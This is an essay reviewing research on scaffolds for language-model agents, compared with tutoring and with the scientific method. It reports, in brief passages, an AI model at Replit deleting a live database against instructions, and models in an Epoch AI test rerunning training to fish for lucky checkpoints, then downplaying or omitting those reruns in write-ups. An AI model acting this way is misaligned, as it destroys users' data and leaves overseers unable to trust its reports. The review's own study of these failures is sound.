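Better models may make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain loop as in a product with subagents and to-do lists. Built-in reasoning also removed the self-conditioning that ordinary models could reduce only with a trimmed history, and Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will build the tools they need as they go, but they think scaffolds will more likely stay important or become more so. Their data cover too short a period to show a trend either way.

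The opposing view is that agents will still need memory and checks outside the model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the harness raised the number of software tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Such trimming may be less valuable with larger windows, though a long enough task would still fill them.

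A more capable model can take over planning, but it can still benefit from outside checks because it may repeat its own errors when it reviews its work. Some failures are also too harmful to allow even once. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the harness denies the agent permission to delete the database, the data are safe even on runs when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

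## Does the scaffolding resemble human education?

Worked examples, written steps, retrieved pages and calculators all have counterparts in a classroom. But a teacher tries to change the student so that the student no longer needs help, whereas a prompt or a retrieved page affects one answer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training resembles teaching more closely, and some researchers now withdraw help during training, much as a tutor would.

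### What a tutor does

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the educational sense of "scaffolding" in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. They watched a tutor help young children build a wooden pyramid, and used the word for help that lets a child do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) lists the six kinds of help that Wood, Bruner and Ross identified: getting the child interested, simplifying the task, keeping the child on course, pointing out what matters, managing frustration and demonstrating a solution.

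The purpose of helping a child build the pyramid was to teach the child. Builders need the same scaffold for the next similar building, but a child who has understood the task should need less help next time. Stone describes a study of mothers in southern Mexico teaching their daughters to weave. As the girls gained experience, the mothers guided their hands less and relied more on words alone.

Educators often link this idea to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. Two children who solve the same problems alone may differ widely in what they can solve with a tutor. According to Stone, the 1976 paper didn't mention Vygotsky, and Courtney Cazden made the connection explicit three years later.

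In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that help counts as scaffolding only if the tutor adjusts it to the learner and eventually removes it (educators call this removal "fading"). He calls permanent support "distributed intelligence". By his definition, retrieval, calculators and agent loops are not scaffolding, because nobody plans to take them away.

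The best-known evidence for adjusting help to the learner has not held up well. In 1978, Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds the pyramid task by four methods, with eight children per method. The children did best alone afterwards if the tutor had given more help after each failure and less after each success. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 children and found no advantage for that method. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, notes that the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978. The eight children who received adjusted help in the original study were the outlier. They had made unusually many attempts and may just have been keener. Smit says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that the result doesn't show that scaffolding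 never works. But because the rule for adjusting help failed its largest test, a method for language models gains little support from resembling it.

### Classroom aids and their counterparts

Novices often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves. Sweller and Cooper demonstrated this worked-example effect with algebra in 1985. Worked examples in a prompt can also help models a great deal, as they did for PaLM-540B on school mathematics. Cui and Sachan (2025) apply an educational concept to models in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*. They define a model's zone as the questions it gets wrong alone but right with suitable examples, and they measured it for eight Llama models.

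An 8-billion-parameter model competed with 70-billion-parameter ones on school mathematics when given the best examples researchers could find. But the researchers used the correct answers to choose those examples, which nobody can do for a new question. A standard method that picks similar examples fell about 20% short. Some examples made a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. The benefit also lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, whereas a student who has studied ten solved equations can still use what they learned after putting the book away.

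Reasoning traces can be compared to self-explanation. Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that the physics students who learned most from worked examples were those who explained the steps to themselves as they read. Their explanations helped them with later problems, while a trace helps the model with the current one. On some tasks, putting thoughts into words makes both people and models perform worse. A trace also resembles the working that a teacher asks a student to show. The teacher reads it to find out what the student misunderstood, assuming that it shows how the student solved the problem. A model's trace often doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

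Retrieval is like an open-book exam because both depend less on memory and more on finding and applying the right passage. But in an exam, the book is usually one that the teacher chose and the student has read. Retrieval software may supply a page that the model never saw in training, and the page may be wrong or about a different case.

The measured effect of calculators on students' skills depends on whether the test allows them. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that skills improved when both lessons and tests included calculators. When tests excluded them, results were mixed, though calculator use did not hold students back. A test without calculators measures the skills students have retained. Tests of models with code interpreters nearly always leave the interpreter on, so they measure the model and interpreter together. That suits a user who will always have the interpreter,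 but it reveals little about what the model has learned.

### Training on its own steps

A model keeps something from its reasoning traces if developers train it on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in a loop:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes steps and an answer for each of thousands of questions whose answers the researchers know.
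2. Where it gets the answer wrong, it sees the right answer and writes steps that lead there.
3. The researchers keep every trace that ends in the right answer. They delete the hint from the second kind, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these traces, then repeat the process with the trained model.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the resulting model scored 72.5%. The original model scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%.

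This is closer to self-explanation than an ordinary trace, because what the model writes affects how it handles later questions. But the loop checks only the final answer, so poor reasoning that leads to a lucky guess becomes training material, and a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. The second step is like a student working backwards from the answer key. It gives the model practice on questions it would otherwise never get right, but it may teach the model to write justifications for answers it already has.

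Developers of later reasoning models mostly use reinforcement learning. Several common methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem, so they learn nothing from a group that all failed or all succeeded. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

u = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

When the model attempts a problem eight times, the chance of a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, is only 7.7% if it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time. The chance is 99.2% if it solves the problem 50% of the time. The model thus learns most from problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for it, a rough counterpart to Vygotsky's zone.

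Hints can bring a hard problem into that range. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 read a small model's attempts every ten training steps and write advice for its prompts. In a simulated household, the small model often put away only one of two objects, so GPT-5.5 added advice on finding and placing the second. For each type of task, at most half of the groups of attempts included the advice, and the final test included none. The model completed 93.9% of the test tasks, compared with 86.7% after training without advice.

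When every training task came with advice, the model scored below that 86.7%. A fixed set of advice from an earlier project lowered the score to 78.6%. Fading therefore has better experimental support in this simulated household than adjusting help to children has from the pyramid study. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, at 1.4 to 2 points over training without hints.

Other groups use simpler rules to reduce help. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which cites Vygotsky, gives the model part of a grading rubric as guidance and reduces that guidance along a fixed curve as training proceeds. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) removes the hints from each problem after the model has tried it a set number of times. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) starts with abstract hints and moves to concrete ones only when the model still fails.

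### Taking the steps away

These methods remove the hints, but the model still writes out its reasoning. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) removed the written reasoning too. It first trained a model to multiply with written steps, then deleted the steps from the training examples a few at a time. GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, could eventually multiply two nine-digit numbers with high accuracy without writing any steps.

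Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, compare learning to work without written steps to learning to drive. A learner thinks about each pedal, while an experienced driver no longer has to, but may make more mistakes when conditions change. They trained transformers on tasks such as keeping a running total that wraps round like a clock. As they removed more of the written steps, accuracy fell on sequences sampled differently from those in training. Wide networks also learned to do without the steps more reliably than deep ones with the same number of weights. If a network simply moved each written step into its own layer, we would expect deep networks to do better, which suggests that the networks may find a shortcut instead.

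When this kind of fading succeeds, it also leaves the reader no written steps to check. A good student who does long multiplication mentally can usually still write it out if a teacher doubts the result. But a model asked to explain its answer afterwards may give an explanation that does not match how it computed the answer.

### Can anyone be taught how to think?

In a 2024 blog post labelled "shower thoughts", the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses education to argue against elaborate agent loops. People learn facts and skills at school, he writes, but their basic way of reasoning rarely changes. Courses in critical thinking and the rationalist movement's methods seem to him to have had almost no effect. Experts, he says, use many well-rehearsed tricks flexibly rather than following a fixed cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting. He therefore expects models to gain more from training on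 feedback than from a loop designed in advance.

Some evidence supports him. According to *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning*, early programmes to raise children's intelligence produced gains of up to 7 or 8 IQ points, which shrank to 1 or 2 within three years.

Ordinary schooling has done better at raising IQ scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results from 42 datasets covering about 616,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so the researchers used only studies designed to separate that tendency from the effect of schooling. One study examined Norway's addition of two years of compulsory education, which took effect at different times in different places, and found that each extra year raised men's later scores by about 3.7 points. Studies of such changes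 in the law found an average gain of 2.1 points per year of schooling. Studies that adjusted for earlier test scores found 1.2 points, and those that compared children born on either side of a school-entry date found 5.2, though none of the school-entry studies followed the children into adulthood.

The gains also appeared on tests of reasoning and memory, which schools don't teach directly. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found the same in 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the benefits last into old age. Millidge is therefore probably too pessimistic about education's effect on thinking.

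Millidge could still be right about loops. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling improves general ability or a collection of narrower skills, or how it does so. Children might learn abstract reasoning at school, or they might learn to concentrate, or learn material that the tests happen to include. None of the studies isolates the effect of teaching an explicit method of thinking. Years of practice with corrections from a teacher are also much more like training, which Millidge favours, than like a loop around a finished model.

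Experiments on models are better evidence of how much scaffolding helps than an analogy with human education. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved one 2022 model's arithmetic, and five words seem unlikely to do that for a person. Yet METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain agent loop as in a sophisticated product. Scaffolding can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and what it would have done without it.

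### Notebooks and instruments

Pea's "distributed intelligence" may be a better comparison for a finished system. He cites Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a ship's crew navigate together using charts and instruments. Needing a chart is not considered a failing in a navigator. Pea writes that fading is "simply out of the question" in many activities that depend on computers.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job of memory, so its contents count among his beliefs. On this view, asking what a model can do without its search tool is a bit like asking what Otto knows without his notebook.

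Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory partly because he always has it with him and trusts it without question. He can do so safely because he wrote the entries himself. A model that trusted web pages in the same way would repeat any falsehood that someone had planted there. Retrieval is therefore safer when the model treats pages as sources to check rather than as an extension of its memory, at least when strangers write the pages.

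Neither comparison shows that a model and a person who write the same steps went through the same process. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but he reports that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people drew on facts and experience. Written justifications are weak evidence of how a model reached its rating, so they can't establish the difference he claims. He also writes that a model cannot check its output against the world, but an agent can do so by running its program and reading the error message.

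Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, draws a related distinction from Vygotsky, who thought that children learn scientific thinking by interacting with adults who already share a culture. Wallis proposes that language models do only "primitive thinking" and lack the mental tools that people acquire through such interaction. This proposal is an interpretation of Vygotsky's theory, not an experimental result.

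The maze experiments are stronger evidence that a model can produce good working without real understanding. One network wrote valid search steps for one kind of maze but could not solve any mazes of another kind. A teacher who saw a student work through the first kind correctly would reasonably expect the student to manage the second, but the only way to know whether a model can solve the second kind is to test it on them.

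## Does the scaffolding resemble the scientific method?

Scaffolds give language models rough versions of several scientific practices, including keeping records, repeating trials and seeking outside criticism. But no common scaffold ensures that an agent changes its conclusion when the evidence contradicts it, and in recent experiments agents often failed to do so.

### What counts as scientific

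Philosophers disagree about whether science has a single method, but five features are enough for a comparison. Karl Popper argued that a theory earns support only from risky tests, meaning ones it could have failed. Scientists also record their procedures, which lets others replicate and criticise the work. They should revise their conclusions when the evidence calls for it.

| Feature of science | Closest scaffold | Where the match fails |
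|---|---|---|
| Risky tests | Running code or looking up a fact that could contradict the answer | The model usually chooses which tests to run |
| Recorded procedure | Reasoning traces and logs of tool calls | A trace may leave out what determined the answer |
| Replication | Repeated runs and voting | Runs of one model tend to share mistakes |
| Criticism by others | A second model as verifier | Different models also share many mistakes |
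| Revision on evidence | None | A loop puts results in the context window, but the model may not act on them |

Retrieval is closest to reading the literature, which scientists have in common with lawyers and historians.

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone finds an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream wasn't evidence for the ring, but chemists could test the idea regardless of where it came from. By the same argument, it may not matter if a model reaches its results unscientifically, as long as something else justifies them.

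### Evidence that agents don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Four domains, including molecular simulation, mainly required the agent to follow a known procedure. Three required it to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, it had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for colour changes, without using up the sample. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

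The best agents came close to full marks on some of the guided procedures. On the hardest versions of the metal task and of a task to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, even the best agents scored below 60%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers searched the results for good and bad patterns of reasoning.

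| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures count runs in which a pattern appeared, so the 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored two thirds of their evidence. The 26% also doesn't mean that agents disregarded three quarters of refutations, because an agent whose hypotheses all hold up has nothing to revise. Unused results were most common in the procedural domains (82% of runs), where many results may only confirm that a step worked. The 60% rate in the hypothesis-driven domains is more worrying, because the answer there depends on interpreting the results.

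The labels seem sound. On 25 runs, they agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But the labels cover only what the agent wrote, and an agent can use a result without mentioning it.

The researchers also placed steps from an earlier successful run in the agents' context window. In the procedural domains, one or two steps were enough to improve results. In the metal, spectra and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, up to the last step or two.

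Repeated runs were unreliable too. In the metal and spectra tasks, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts. This adds little to the accuracy figures, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed five times in a row only 3% of the time.

### Did the scaffold make so little difference?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix these problems. In their statistical model of task success, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, reasoning ability for 41.4%, and the task's domain and open-endedness together for 30.1%. In their abstract, they attribute the 41.4% to the "base model", but it covers only the reasoning ability they estimated from 20 to 25 test questions per domain.

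The 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds in general because the two scaffolds were so similar. Both were plain loops with the same tools, and neither had a separate critic or a record of hypotheses. In ReAct, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, while in the other scaffold it made tool calls in a format that the provider's software could read directly.

The head-start experiment is a stronger test of whether extra context helps, but a partial solution serves a different purpose from a critic. The study also tested only three models, which provides little basis for estimating how much a model's ability matters, and developers have since released stronger models.

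### Changing the evidence

A more direct way to find out whether an agent uses its data is to change the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with newer models and 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made altered copies of each dataset. One kept the evidence for the right answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different answer.

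In one run, an agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was missing, but chose it anyway as "the only option left" and received full marks on the benchmark.

Zhang and Li counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also passed two tests. It had to change its answer or report a problem when the evidence was missing, and switch to the other answer when the evidence supported it. The table gives percentages.

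| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded. Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest grounded score, partly because when the evidence was missing, it often changed its answer without reporting a problem.

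Keeping an answer against the data is not always unscientific. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Suppose earlier research puts the odds in favour of PECAM1 at 99 to 1, and a new dataset favours another gene by 10 to 1. The odds are still about 10 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, so a biologist might reasonably suspect the dataset. But the biologist should report the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one.

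The question format was partly responsible, since agents had to pick one of the listed answers. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit they received for answers without evidence, but adding it didn't help when the evidence was reversed.

In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence 93% of the time, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data, but when they saw familiar names they seem to have leaned towards answers they had already learned. This would be a serious weakness in research that might overturn accepted knowledge.

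An inability to update probabilities doesn't seem to be the problem either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that when a problem determines the correct result, modern reasoning models apply Bayes' rule exactly, and suggests that they may no longer need a harness to update beliefs for them. But applying the rule when asked is easier than recognising mid-analysis that a result requires it.

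### Does recording hypotheses change conclusions?

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a harness that makes an agent record its hypotheses, evidence and beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. The record keeps every earlier entry, so a researcher can see what changed the agent's assessment.

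The agent used this harness to study which crystal structures a simulation method favours, and why. It gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 as evidence came in. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. These failures led it to look for an exception, which became part of its final rule.

The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same model and simulation tools but only planned its work. They ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the harness, updates usually followed evidence. This difference is partly built in, because the harness has a tool for updating beliefs and the researchers counted its use as an update.

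Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the two agents' final conclusions, so their study doesn't show whether recording improves them. The agent also judged its own evidence. Every hypothesis it initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean that its initial ratings were accurate or that it tested those hypotheses too leniently. A better experiment would use questions with known answers and count how often each agent got them right.

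A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason gives some indirect evidence. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, get a yes and learn very little. Trying 1, 2, 10 would also get a yes, but would prove the guess wrong. Only six people gave the right rule at their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it. On average, those six tested 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong.

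Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting versions with reasoning on and off separately. Each model had to state its current guess before every test. All eleven ran more tests that fitted their guess than tests that broke it. Reasoning helped models find the rule, but not by leading them to run a larger share of tests that broke their guess. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of tests that broke its guess to tests that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

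Stating a hypothesis was not enough to make models test it severely. The researchers prompted models to look for counterexamples, either by testing a set that was opposite to the last one in some respect or by working out the rule and its reverse together. Across the six models with reasoning on, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

A test that fits the current guess can still refute it. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the rule is "numbers going up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but not the rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) credits this point to Klayman and Ha (1987). The ratio therefore measures bias fairly only when the hidden rules are broader than the guesses, as Jhaveri and colleagues say their rules generally were.

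### People neglect refutation too

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that agents lack a habit that scientists acquire through years of practice. When scientists get a result, even a welcome one, they ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. Models can answer this question when prompted, but don't reliably raise it themselves. The main evidence for this claim is the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent support.

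Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that his company's model reasons as a person would, without a proof checker. Even if he is right, Wason's results suggest that reasoning like a person does little to prevent confirmation bias.

Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but say the fair comparison is between models and science as a whole, where reviewers, rivals and failed replications expose mistakes. A group of models may not provide the same correction because their ideas are so alike. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend about 100 published papers. For the materials-science papers, the effective number of distinct ideas in ten hypotheses was 2.9 when they all came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. Human communities can also be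 slow to correct themselves. Researchers were hostile for years to Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, which later won a Nobel prize.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, go further and argue that expert communities create scientific knowledge, largely through conversation. In a 2014 study, Collins showed gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that challenged the standard way of detecting the waves. The physicists decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised it as a familiar type of crank paper. Much of this judgement comes from talking to colleagues, which leaves no text for a model to learn from.

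An agent could look up some of these clues, such as an author's publication record, but deciding how much weight each one deserves would be harder. Collins and Thorne's argument applies mainly to new and disputed research. They accept that machines could contribute to fields where experts already agree on procedures, such as molecular biology.

### Agents doing open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

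The agents did all the engineering and proposed sensible hypotheses, but they rejected some without the adequate tests that the scientific method requires. They abandoned their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests that were too small to show whether the hypotheses were true. When several detection methods failed, one agent concluded that no such method could work.

A reviewing subagent rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were still too small.

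The study covers only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them harsher. The core team says it doubts that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar test by Epoch AI with a numerical target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for training time, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

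Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. By contrast, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped attractive claims that their data didn't support. A target score may have encouraged the reruns, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

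### Can sound justification make up for unscientific discovery?

In mathematics it can, because a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how a model found the proof.

In experimental science, discovery and justification are harder to separate, because the same agent often chooses the tests and reports the results. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. After 20 runs, the chance of at least one pass is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reviewer who sees only the successful run can't judge it properly, so the justification has to include a full record of the attempts.

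Passing an outside test also supports only the claim that was tested. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave agents data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. One agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but chose the familiar rule that drag is proportional to speed because it was simpler. Its rule still predicted new data well enough to pass. All five agents in the drag worlds passed, though only one had found the right law. With altered gravity, four of five found the right law, but only one predicted well enough to pass. These are early results from 22 of 60 planned trials, but they show why accurate predictions don't establish that an explanation is correct.

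Independent replication can make up for much of this. If another team tests the claim on new data in a way that would expose the most likely wrong explanations, how the agent reached the claim matters little. But such tests are slow and expensive. According to Bisht and colleagues, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had made 736 of them by the time the work was published. Until someone runs such a test, how an agent handled its evidence is one of the few clues to whether its conclusion is correct.
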